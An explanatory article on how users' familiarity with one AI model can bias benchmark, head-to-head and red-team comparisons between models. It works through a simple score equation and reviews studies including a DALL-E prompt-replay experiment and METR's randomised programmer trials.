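# User familiarity with an AI model as a source of bias in comparisons between models

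## What familiarity with a model is and when it biases a comparison

An AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini produces text, code or actions in response to written instructions, called prompts. Buyers compare models to find out which does a job best, and regulators compare them to find out which could do serious harm. These comparisons come up in four main settings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers run several models on it and compare their scores. In a head-to-head comparison, people work with two models on the same kind of task, or read answers from both, and researchers see which model does better or which one people prefer. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. In human oversight, people check what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong, and researchers can test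 how well people do this with different models.

People take part in these comparisons, if only by writing the prompts. Somebody who has used one model for a year has learned how to phrase requests to it, which faults to work around and which answers to distrust. If that person then tries a rival model for an afternoon, the rival may well look worse than it is. The results do differ, but part of the difference comes from the person's experience with the first model. Statisticians call such experience a confound, meaning something that differs between the things compared and also affects the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for theirs.

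### Four kinds of experience

The phrase "experience with AI" is too vague to be much use here because it covers at least four things, which bias a comparison in different ways or not at all.

Familiarity is what a person has learned about a particular model by using it, including which phrasings work, how to work around its problems, and which errors it typically makes. For example, a paralegal might notice that model A starts making up case numbers when she asks for ten precedents at once, and so begin asking for three at a time. This helps with model A but may not help with model B, which might handle ten precedents without trouble or start making them up by the second.

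General skill at using AI carries over from model to model. A programmer will tend to get better help from both A and B if he pastes in the whole error message, explains what he has already tried and asks for a test along with the fix.

Domain skill is knowledge of the task itself. In *LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* (2025), the software engineer Modern Descartes describes how it affects a model's answers. Asking a model "what can cause runny nose" produced cautious advice to see a doctor, while asking for a "runny nose differential diagnosis", as a medical student would, produced the clinical detail the engineer wanted. The engineer is an expert in server code and could ask the coding assistant Cursor for exactly the right changes in the right order. In browser code, where the engineer was a novice, vaguer requests to Cursor produced a result the engineer calls "completely useless".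 The engineer's explanation is that models learn from the writing of both novices and experts, and the wording of a question determines which kind of answer they give. This is one person's account, without measurements, but it shows how easily an observer could mistake domain skill for familiarity, since a well-worded prompt may come from medical training rather than long practice with the model.

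A stored set-up is whatever a user has built around one model outside their own head, such as saved memory, custom instructions, prompt files and tools. A company's two hundred lines of standing instructions for A are one example. People can copy, delete or convert a set-up, which they can't do with familiarity. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a command that OpenAI suggests running in Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the model GPT-5.5. The agent follows an upgrade guide that includes light instructions for rewriting the prompts.

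Familiarity is harder to separate from general AI skill, because users cannot tell which of their habits would work on another model without trying them there. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) ran a similar test with written advice instead of human habits. It distilled the reasoning of four models on programming tasks into prompts, then tested each prompt on the model it came from and on the other three. A model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt raised it by 1.3. So a little over a third of the gain carried over between models, and the other 2.2 points depended on the match between prompt and model. The split varied a lot by task. When the models had to predict the errors (exceptions) a program would raise, 4.4 of the 6.0 points carried over. When they had to predict a program's input,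 a model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points and another model's prompt lowered it by 0.7. Human habits may divide differently, but there is little reason to expect them to be entirely general or entirely specific to one model.

### The score equation

Some notation will help. When a person does a task with a model,

score = model effect + user's ability + gain from familiarity + noise

or M + U + F + noise for short. M is what the model contributes, whoever uses it. U is what the person contributes with any model, so it contains both general AI skill and domain skill. F is the extra that this person gets from this model because of what they have learned about it. It is zero for a newcomer with no relevant habits, and it can be negative if habits picked up elsewhere get in the way. Noise is luck: an easy task, a bad night's sleep, the randomness in a model's output.

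The benefit of a stored set-up has no separate symbol. If participants use their own set-ups in the comparison, F includes that benefit, because it also applies to only one model. The researchers then can't separate the effect of what participants know from the effect of what their files contain.

Now let the same people use both models, and subtract. Their ability drops out:

score(A) − score(B) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [F(A) − F(B)] + noise

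Familiarity does not cancel out of the comparison, and recruiting more participants of the same kind does not help. A larger sample reduces the noise but leaves F(A) − F(B) unchanged, so a big study can produce a precise but wrong estimate. If one group of people uses A and a different group uses B, U may also differ between the groups and add a second source of bias.

In a hypothetical example, habitual users of model A score 74 with A and 72 on their first day with model B, so A seems better by 2 points. If familiarity with A adds 5 points and these users have no familiarity with B, they would have scored 69 with A as new users. B is therefore the better model by 3 points.

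The result reverses if familiarity adds more than 2 points, which is the size of A's apparent lead. Readers can roughly check any published comparison by asking how large a gain from familiarity would overturn the result, and whether a gain of that size is plausible for the task and the people involved.

Adding the terms is a simplification that works well enough for one group at one time, but practice doesn't necessarily add 5 points on every model. Practice helps less with a model that handles badly phrased requests well, and a score near the top of the scale can't rise by 5 points. So F needs a separate value for each model, and this can change which model scores higher, as shown below.

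### Missing practice and carried-over habits

Familiarity with A can bias the comparison in two ways. One is that users have learned which techniques work well with A but have not had time to find those that work well with B. This bias goes away over time as users move up B's learning curve, which plots performance against amount of practice.

The other route is that users carry habits over from A to B. The paralegal may keep asking for three precedents at a time and waste an hour. A more serious mistake would be to trust B on a kind of question that A always got right. A beginner has no such habits, so on the first day with B, a veteran of A may do worse than a beginner of equal ability. In the invented example, suppose these habits lower the users' scores with B by 1 point. Then F(B) is −1, and B is the better model by 4 points instead of 3.

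But carried-over habits can help too. The closest thing to a direct test is to move prompts between models, since prompts are written according to a user's habits, and the results are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used software to tune prompts for particular models on chess puzzles, then tried each prompt on other models. Out of 49 pairings of a prompt with another model, average accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved all seven of the others. Of all the prompts, the one tuned for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned for, but it made five of the other seven worse.

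*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models on judging whether one statement follows from another and found that prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Prompts adapted to one model's failures did not generally fix another's. The best evidence that prompts do transfer between models is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which cut the worked examples in prompts to a minimum for one model at a time, then ran each shortened prompt on five other models, ten times per pairing. The prompts usually still worked, but one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five.

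Habits from A may therefore make B look either worse or better than it would if a beginner were using it. The Flash Lite result suggests that the habits that fit A most closely are the most likely to worsen results with other models, but it comes from a single prompt and a game of chess.

### What the comparison should estimate

"B is better by 3" describes how the two models would compare if nobody had practised with either. It is just as reasonable to ask how they compare under other conditions. A comparison's target quantity is exactly what it is meant to estimate, and four target quantities matter here.

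Performance on first use is how well a model works for people who have not yet learned anything about it. This is the relevant measure when a model will be deployed to occasional users. If a city council puts an assistant on its website, for example, most visitors will use it once or twice and never develop habits.

Performance after practice is how well people do with a model once they have stopped getting better at using it. This is a useful measure for deciding which model to buy, at least for a firm that signs a contract for several years and can tolerate a few weeks of clumsy use.

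Performance at best elicitation is what a model can do when skilled people with ample time and money try to get the most out of it. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do. This measure is useful for assessing risk because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause harm, even if most users would fail. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring it because what a model can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and early warning gives institutions time to prepare. They asked an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable manual intervention.

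Their method also lets people step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. This is sensible for finding an upper limit, but it makes the result depend partly on the user, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to separate the agent's work from the helper's. They also warn that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, since results may vary more between runs than between agents. Familiarity makes ranking harder still, because a team that knows A well will get closer to A's limit than to B's.

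Finally, a comparison can measure how well models perform with users as they are now, with their existing habits. This helps with a different deployment decision, which is whether to switch a workforce to another model this month.

Adding a few more invented figures to the example shows how these can conflict. B is easy to use from the start, so practice with it adds only 1 point. Experts who spare no effort can score 88 with A and 80 with B. Half of a company's staff are used to A and half to B, and the two halves are equally able.

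| Target quantity | Score with A | Score with B | Higher score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 69 | 72 | B by 3 | Deployment to occasional users |
| After practice | 74 | 73 | A by 1 | Buying for the long term |
| Best elicitation | 88 | 80 | A by 8 | Risk assessment |
| Users as they now are | 71.5 | 72.5 | B by 1 | Switching a workforce now |

Nothing about the models changes from row to row. In the risk assessment, of course, A's higher score is bad news about A.

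The bottom row depends on what share of the company's staff is used to each model. Staff who are used to A score 74 with A and 72 with B. Staff who are used to B score 69 with A and 73 with B. If a share p of the staff is used to A, then A's average lead is 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4. So A has the higher average only if more than two thirds of the staff are used to it. Two companies with identical tasks and equally able staff could rightly choose different models.

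### Is familiarity an error?

One view is that the effect of familiarity is an error that a good comparison should remove. A claim such as "A is better than B" is about the models, so it should hold for people who did not take part in the comparison. The bias also raises a question of fairness, because it tends to favour whichever model already has the most users, and people testing a new model will have learned their skills on an established one. In safety work the bias is dangerous, because red teamers who are new to a model may find fewer of its weaknesses and report it as safer than it is.

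The problem with this view is that every user brings expectations to a new model. The "model effect" that remains after the correction is therefore the effect for an imagined newcomer with no expectations. That quantity is useful, but it is only one of the four above, and a long-term buyer may not care about it.

Another view therefore treats familiarity as part of what a buyer or regulator needs to know. A hospital that licenses a model is buying the work its staff will do with it. If the staff need three months to become good at using the model, that is a drawback of the product. If the model works well even with clumsy requests, that is an advantage, and an analysis that removes the effects of practice altogether may hide it. A regulator can similarly argue that if many people already know how to get harmful help from A, this adds to the risk that A poses today.

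All of this seems right, but it doesn't justify leaving familiarity mixed into the result, because the participants in a published study have different habits from the hospital's staff. On the invented figures above, A would lead by 1.4 points in a trial where nine in ten participants were used to A, but a company where only three in ten are used to A would do better with B, by 2.2 points. The buyer who cares most about familiarity therefore has the strongest reason to want M and F reported separately, so that they can be combined in the proportions that fit the buyer's own staff.

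The remaining view is that the problem is fading because newer models need less careful prompting. OpenAI's advice partly supports this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, the company told developers to start again with the smallest prompt that works, and only then add detail, using representative examples. If a short, plain request is enough, clever phrasings collected over a year help little. Software can now also convert stored set-ups, as the Codex command does.

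But the same advice can also be read as evidence that familiarity still matters. OpenAI thought the warning necessary because instructions that developers had written for older models could hold the new one back, which is an example of bias from carried-over habits. The chess experiment dates from October 2026, and some of its prompts still did not transfer well between models. Phrasing is also only one part of familiarity. Users learn which answers to distrust, and shorter prompts don't make that knowledge less valuable or quicker to acquire. Advice on prompting is therefore weak evidence that the gain from familiarity is shrinking. Showing that would require repeating the same trial across several generations of models.

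### How much practice can build up

A better argument that familiarity is small is that nobody keeps a model long enough to learn it. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that AI models now have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. The data came from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from applications to hundreds of models. If "half-life" has its usual meaning, a model keeps about a quarter of its traffic after twelve weeks. Somebody who uses a model for an hour every working day gets thirty hours of practice in six weeks, which is enough to pick up some tricks but far less than years of experience.

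Earlier figures in Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* show this turnover across seven months of traffic up to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams. In Anthropic's Claude Opus family, version 4.1 had most of the traffic in October 2025 and version 4.5 had most in January. By April, version 4.6 was dominant and version 4.7 had nearly a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month. The older versions were still available throughout, so teams moved by choice. A later edition, *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), lists the Chinese model GLM 5.2 among the gateway's top models by volume two weeks after its release.

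These numbers don't apply very directly to people, because they count traffic from applications. A developer can switch an application to another model by editing a line of configuration, and its users may not notice. If they don't, their familiarity goes out of date and they carry their old habits over to the new model. The totals also give most weight to the heaviest customers. Vercel found that teams sending more than ten million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, while teams sending between 100 and 1,000 used one. A single person surely resembles the small team more than the large one, and can easily get used to a single model.

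Users also don't all switch to a new model at once. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for mid-November 2026 show 10.2% of teams using the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.4% using Claude Haiku 5.5. The investor Tunguz, citing data from the company Ramp, reports that Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens (the units of text that models process) a month after its launch, and points to its price as a reason. The investment firm a16z looked at traffic on OpenRouter, another service that gives access to many models, and found that some models stay in use unexpectedly long without leading on benchmarks. It suggests that users prefer their personality and conversational style. Some of that preference may itself be familiarity, since people often like what they are used to, but traffic data cannot show whether it is.

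A short half-life would keep familiarity small if every new version wiped the slate clean. Much of the movement in Vercel's data, however, is from one version of a family to the next, and habits may survive the move. A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that users gain d points from practice with each version before they leave it, and that a fraction r of what they have gained survives each move. After many versions, the gain just before a move settles at a level G where

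G = d + rG, so G = d / (1 − r)

If d = 2 and nothing survives, G is 2 points. If 60% survives, G is 5 points, as in the worked example. Users can therefore be quite familiar with a model even when versions are replaced rapidly, provided that the versions resemble one another.

Whether they do seems to vary, even within one company's products. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, which Willison quotes, warns developers that they cannot simply swap it in for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and should tune their prompts afresh, as they would for an unfamiliar family of models. That advice implies a low r, at least for prompts. For the move to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers to keep their current setting for reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before answering) as a baseline and compare it with the next level down, so the old habit is a decent starting point that needs adjusting. OpenAI's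 *Using GPT-6* again links to separate guidance on migration and on prompting. These documents are all for developers, and none gives a value of r for ordinary users, who have no migration guide and will mostly carry on as before.

This makes "new to the model" ambiguous in a study of human users. Someone who has used Claude Sonnet since version 4 has no practice with the next Sonnet on the day of its release, but may already know much about its manner and faults. A researcher who asks only about the new version would record their familiarity as zero.

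## How much users' experience changes results

A replay test is the most direct way to measure how much of a score comes from the user. Researchers collect the prompts that people wrote for one model and run them unchanged on another, so any difference in the results comes from the models. They can also compare the second model's results on these prompts with its results on prompts that people wrote for it from the start. This second comparison shows how much users gain by adapting to the model.

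### Running the same prompts on two models

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran a replay test on two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and its more capable successor DALL-E 3. In December 2023 they asked people online to copy a target picture by describing it to a model. Each of the 1,893 participants in the final sample had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and participants didn't know which model they were using. One group used DALL-E 2, another used DALL-E 3, and the third used DALL-E 3 with a hidden extra step, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image generator received it.

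To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and measured how similar each was to the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. On average, people who used DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people who used DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

Some weeks later the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. They made fresh images even for the original pairings, in case the models had changed in the meantime. Write Q(m, p) for the average score when model m runs prompts by users of model p. The total gain then splits in two:

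Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

0.0164 ≈ 0.0084 + 0.0079

The first bracket compares the same DALL-E 2 prompts on the two models, so 0.0084 is the model's contribution. The second compares the two groups' prompts on DALL-E 3, so 0.0079 is what users gained by adapting their prompts. Because users were randomly assigned to the groups, differences in ability should roughly cancel.

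DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users and just as rich in nouns and adjectives, and they refined their earlier prompts more. When run on DALL-E 2, their prompts scored only 0.0020 better than those DALL-E 2 users wrote, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). What they had learned therefore seems to have helped mainly with DALL-E 3, which suggests it was familiarity with that model rather than general AI skill.

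Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the gain came from users, but that share depends on the order of the steps. If the prompts change first and the model second, the new prompts add 0.0020 and the new model adds the other 0.0144, so users account for 12% of the gain instead of 48%. Both orders are valid. Most of the users' contribution appears only when the new prompts are used with the new model, so that part can't be attributed to just one of them.

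The size of DALL-E 3's lead with each group's prompts is more useful to someone comparing models. The table also includes a second experiment, on logos.

| Prompts used | DALL-E 3's lead in copying pictures | DALL-E 3's lead in designing logos |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users' prompts on both models | 0.0084 | 0.75 |
| DALL-E 3 users' prompts on both models | 0.0144 | about 0.8 |
| Each model with its own users' prompts | 0.0164 | 0.81 |

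In the copying task, a researcher who tested both models with prompts from DALL-E 2 users would still have found DALL-E 3 ahead, but with only half the lead it had with its own users.

The estimate of 0.0079 is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation could account for a small part of the total gain or most of it. The benefit seems to have been widespread, since the researchers detected no difference in the benefit between poor results and good ones.

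The published version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds the logo experiment, from the summer of 2025. The 1,857 participants designed logos for invented organisations, such as a family brewery in Vermont. There was no target to match, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, picked the better logo from each of nearly 21 million pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into scores. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time adapted prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.81 gain, or 7%, which was not statistically significant.

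The researchers explain the difference by saying that adapting matters when there is a fixed target, and much less when many different results would do. This is plausible, but the two percentages exaggerate the contrast. Adaptation contributed about 0.09 standard deviations in the copying task and 0.04 in the logo task, while the model's contribution rose from 0.10 to 0.53. So the users' share fell mostly because the model's contribution was five times as large. The experiments also took place eighteen months apart and used different scoring methods, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

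An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would move a result from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This is a modest effect, but the difference between two rival models may well be smaller.

Software can undo what users learn. In the copying task, the group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote lost 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because GPT-4 added details that did not suit the target. Rewriting made no significant difference for logos. Many AI products change prompts before the model receives them, so a comparison between products partly measures how well each one preserves what its users meant.

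It is hard to say how far these results apply to somebody who has used a chatbot for a year. Participants had 25 minutes, so the experiments measured only the first stage of familiarity. Replayed prompts also stay the same whatever the new model produces. A DALL-E 2 user who switched would see the new images and start adjusting their prompts, so 0.0079 is closer to the loss from never adapting than to the loss from switching.

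Replays are also harder to do with chatbots. The image generators treated every prompt separately, but a user's third message to a chatbot is usually a reply to its second answer, and may make no sense if another model answered differently. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), people also change the tasks they attempt once they see what a model can do. If researchers assign users to two models at random, they may therefore end up scoring the models on different tasks. A fixed set of prompts avoids this mismatch but leaves out the users' adaptation. Jahani and colleagues avoided the mismatch by giving each participant one picture to copy.

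They leave text, programming and scientific research to future work. The prompt-transfer experiments described earlier do cover text and code, but software wrote or trimmed those prompts, so the experiments do not show what people learn.

### Long-standing users of Claude

Studies of what people learn over months usually lack random assignment. For example, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, used its own records from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded.

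The long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Their tasks may have been easier, so Anthropic compared users only within narrow categories, such as financial analysis of particular companies, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the version of Claude, the type of use and the user's country.

Adjusting for tasks may remove some of the effect of real learning, because users also learn which tasks are worth bringing to Claude. But there are stronger reasons to doubt that the gain from practice is 4 points.

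One possible explanation is survivorship. People who got poor results are more likely to have left, and Anthropic's data don't include those who left. Suppose that nobody improves, and that new users are split equally between two groups, one that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 55% of the time. New users then average 65%. If 70% of the first group but only 30% of the second are still there after six months, the remaining users average 69%, which is 4 points higher even though nobody has learned anything.

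Early adopters also differ from people who came later. Requests about AI research and startup fundraising came from users with some of the longest tenure, while requests for haikus and sports scores came from newer users. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for every year since sign-up. Comparing people within one category of task doesn't fully remove these differences, because a professional analyst and a student who both ask for a company valuation still differ in domain skill. Anthropic did not adjust for users' training.

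Claude's grading may also have distorted the comparison, since its mistakes would cancel out only if they were the same for both groups. Long-standing users go back and forth with Claude more and hand over whole jobs less often, so their conversations contain more signs of whether they were satisfied. When grading, Claude may also miss the errors it made when answering. If newer users catch fewer of those errors, the grading makes them look more successful than they are and makes the gap between the groups look too small.

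Finally, time since sign-up is a poor measure of practice with any one model. Anthropic took its sample three months after it released Claude Opus 4.5 and just as it released Opus 4.6, so nobody could have had six months of practice with either. The measure also doesn't account for how often people use Claude, so somebody who signed up in 2023 and came back twice counts as a long-standing user. Nor does it include experience with other models, so somebody who has used ChatGPT for three years and Claude for a week counts as new, even though much of what they know probably carries over.

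Anthropic acknowledges the problems of survivorship and early adopters, and expects more data to help separate their effects from those of learning. For now the figure isn't even an upper limit, because some of the problems make the gap too large and others may make it too small. METR (2026), a research institute that tests the abilities of AI models, says such data in general are cheap to collect and cover a huge range of tasks, but are typically biased by selection effects.

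### Programmers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

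The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show a bias between two models, but the researchers did record how much practice the programmers had. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor, and AI slowed those programmers down about as much as it slowed the others. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each programmer did with AI made little difference. The researchers also found no clear trend in the slowdown over programmers' first 50 hours with Cursor. The only programmer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI.

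That last result is now much weaker. After publication, a second programmer corrected their reported experience with Cursor to more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this programmer down. With both programmers included, the estimate for people with over 50 hours of experience drops from a 25% speedup to about zero.

The lack of a trend before 50 hours is also weak evidence, because the trial was small. METR's interval for the overall slowdown is 2% to 39%, or about 18 points either side of the middle. An estimate from half the jobs would have a margin of roughly 26 points, and a comparison between two halves would have one of roughly 37. Practice could therefore have improved results by 20 or 30 points without producing a detectable trend.

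In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Willison argued that the result mainly reflects a steep learning curve. More than half of the programmers had never used Cursor, and in his view they were slower because they were still learning it.

In a reply that Willison published, Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, pointed out that some earlier trials had found speedups among programmers with no more practice than those in this trial, so inexperience can't explain why its result was different. More than 90% of the programmers had reasonable experience of prompting, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill until they saw the results. Forecasters who knew how experienced the programmers were had still predicted a large speedup. But Rush accepted that some skills may only develop after hundreds of hours, a possibility the trial could not test.

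Rush's first point is a good answer to the claim that inexperience explains the slowdown. It is weaker because several of the earlier trials used small, artificial tasks, and practice may matter more in a project with a million lines of code. The forecasts are less persuasive, since they show only what people believed. The two sides disagree about how much skill with a chatbot carries over to an editor like Cursor. If little of it does, many of these programmers were beginners rather than experienced users.

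Willison agreed that no single factor was likely to explain the result, but he favored another one, how well the programmers knew their own projects. The trial offers some support for this, because AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Knowing the work well can therefore reduce the measured benefit of AI, because an expert has less to gain from help.

Rush also pointed out that experienced AI users may get worse at working without AI, which is a problem for any trial that compares their work with and without it. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes alone and 70 with AI. A year later, it takes 66 minutes with AI but 72 alone, because the programmer is out of practice. AI now appears to save 8% of the time instead of adding 17%, although the programmer has become only 4 minutes faster with it. A comparison of two AI models avoids this problem because it doesn't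 need a baseline without AI.

Even a clear trend with hours of Cursor use would have been hard to attribute to familiarity with a model, because Cursor lets people choose between models. In the screen recordings the researchers examined, programmers used three versions of Claude Sonnet, two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any improvement over hours of Cursor use is at least partly tool skill, meaning skill with a particular product whichever model it runs.

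### Why the follow-up does not show the value of practice

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, by which time more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original programmers took part again, along with 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers were 18% faster and the new ones 4% faster. Practice is one possible explanation for the difference.

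Chance could easily have produced the difference between the returning and new programmers. The interval for the returning programmers runs from 38% faster to 9% slower, and for the new ones from 15% faster to 9% slower. The difference between the two groups is 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or could favour the new programmers.

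The two groups also weren't divided by how much they had practiced with AI. The "new" programmers were new to METR's trial, but some may have used AI every day for a year. The returning programmers had worked mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet the first time, so what they had learned about those models may have been out of date.

The groups differed in other ways too. The ten who returned were willing to do about half their work without AI for $50 an hour, instead of the original $150, so they may not be typical of the original sixteen. The new programmers came from a wider set of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more. This difference should have favoured the new programmers, so it could be hiding a benefit of practice, but nobody can tell how large a benefit.

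METR itself considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore probably understates how much AI helps, and the size of the understatement may differ between the two groups.

Comparing the returning programmers with their earlier results can't measure the effect of practice either, because the models and tools had improved, the pay had fallen, and the programmers chose their jobs differently.

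### Workarounds that programmers describe

Programmers who held back certain jobs evidently had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data by the blogger TFD, suggests that such judgements are partly right. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all jobs, but by 12% on jobs that programmers had predicted it would make much faster.

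Programmers also often mention choosing the right tasks when they describe how they work with AI. Some in METR's second trial said they now take on different kinds of task to make use of what AI does well. Quentin Anthony, who took part in the first trial, told the newsletter of the software company DX that prompting and engineering are separate skills, but that whether a task suits today's models at all matters more.

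Users also form habits about what to distrust. In the first trial, 75% of the programmers said they read every line of code the AI wrote. One complained that it acted like a new contributor to the project and made changes in the wrong places. Another had learned that one line had to stay because it kept old data working, and found this very hard to explain to the model.

These accounts are more reliable about what people do than about how much it helps, since the same programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by nearly 40 percentage points. They also mostly describe general skill with AI rather than familiarity with a particular model, since a programmer who reads every line Claude writes would probably do the same with Gemini.

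### Habits from earlier tools and models

Knowing an object's usual purpose can stop people from seeing other uses for it, which psychologists call functional fixedness. In the classic experiment, people given a candle and a box of tacks failed to see that the box could hold the candle. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) looked for something similar in 450 people, who each used ChatGPT to work through a question such as which of three diets is best.

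People who often used voice assistants like Alexa expected less help from ChatGPT with instructions and decisions, and people who often used search engines expected less help with summarising. But the correlations were around 0.1, so past use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these expectations.

The differences in behaviour look larger. People who searched the web daily wrote prompts with a median of 60 characters, against 23 for those who searched rarely. Liu and colleagues also report that heavy search users changed their prompts less from one turn to the next, as people might when refining a search. But averaged over whole sessions, daily searchers changed their prompts slightly more than rare searchers did. The paper also gives two conflicting breakdowns of how often participants had used ChatGPT, so its measure of past experience calls for some caution.

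The participants judged their own success, so the study can't show whether old habits led to worse answers. When ChatGPT fell short of their expectations, they wrote more detailed and more varied prompts, so the habits were not completely fixed. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot is a much bigger change than moving between two chatbots. Habits learned on one chatbot probably suit another better than search habits do, but users may also be slower to notice the ones that don't fit.

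Evidence on moving between two models comes from Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. They studied about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They separated the request in each opening prompt from the wording around it, such as "could you please write me". This wording settled within a handful of conversations, and phrases that people used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often later.

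The website offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on separate pages with identical-looking interfaces. When people moved to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. This suggests that people notice a new model and become less tied to their old habits, which would limit how long those habits affect results. A comparison held during someone's first few sessions with a new model may therefore take place while they are still experimenting. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether any of the wording worked better, and people who chose to switch may already have been more adventurous.

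Their results also cast doubt on measuring experience in months, as Anthropic did. If habits depend on what people happened to try first, two people with six months of practice may have learned quite different things.

Prompting habits can also shift across a whole population as models improve. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating exactly what the model should do to leaving it to work that out. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users had learned how much ChatGPT could infer. The two sets may come from different people, so new kinds of user could explain some of the change.

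If users have learned to write shorter prompts, this could bias a comparison, and they would hardly notice. Someone whose usual model fills in the gaps may give a rival model the same short prompt, get a poor answer, and blame the rival for a problem caused by missing detail in the prompt. Someone used to a model that needs everything spelled out would write a longer prompt from the start and might see little difference between the two models.

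### What each study isolates

A study can measure familiarity with one model only if it separates that familiarity from general skill with AI and skill with the tool. Most of the studies compare people who differ in more than one of these.

| Evidence | What differs between the groups | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jahani and colleagues, replay test | Which model they used for up to 25 minutes, set by chance | Familiarity with one image model, at an early stage |
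| Becker and colleagues, by hours of Cursor use | Practice with an editor that offers several models | Mostly tool skill, along with differences between people |
| METR, returning against new programmers | Whether they took part in the first trial | None of the three |
| Anthropic, by time since sign-up | When they joined Claude | All three together, along with who joined early and who stayed |
| Liu and colleagues, by past use of other tools | How often they used search engines, voice assistants and ChatGPT | Habits from other tools, without an independent score |
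| Zhu and colleagues, before and after a change of model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, by the users' own choice | Changes in wording, without any score |

The studies also don't separate the effect of general AI skill well. Almost everyone in METR's first trial had already used chatbots, so there were hardly any beginners to compare them with, and Anthropic's records don't show what its new users had learned elsewhere. There is some direct data on skill with a specific tool, but it comes from only a handful of programmers with up to 50 hours of practice and two with more.

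Familiarity with one text or coding model, built up over weeks or months, is the least measured of the three. None of these studies took people with long practice on one such model and scored them on a rival. The only direct estimates of how much familiarity raises scores are the gains of 0.04 and 0.09 standard deviations that people made in under half an hour with an image generator. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

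## Setting prompts fairly in benchmark comparisons

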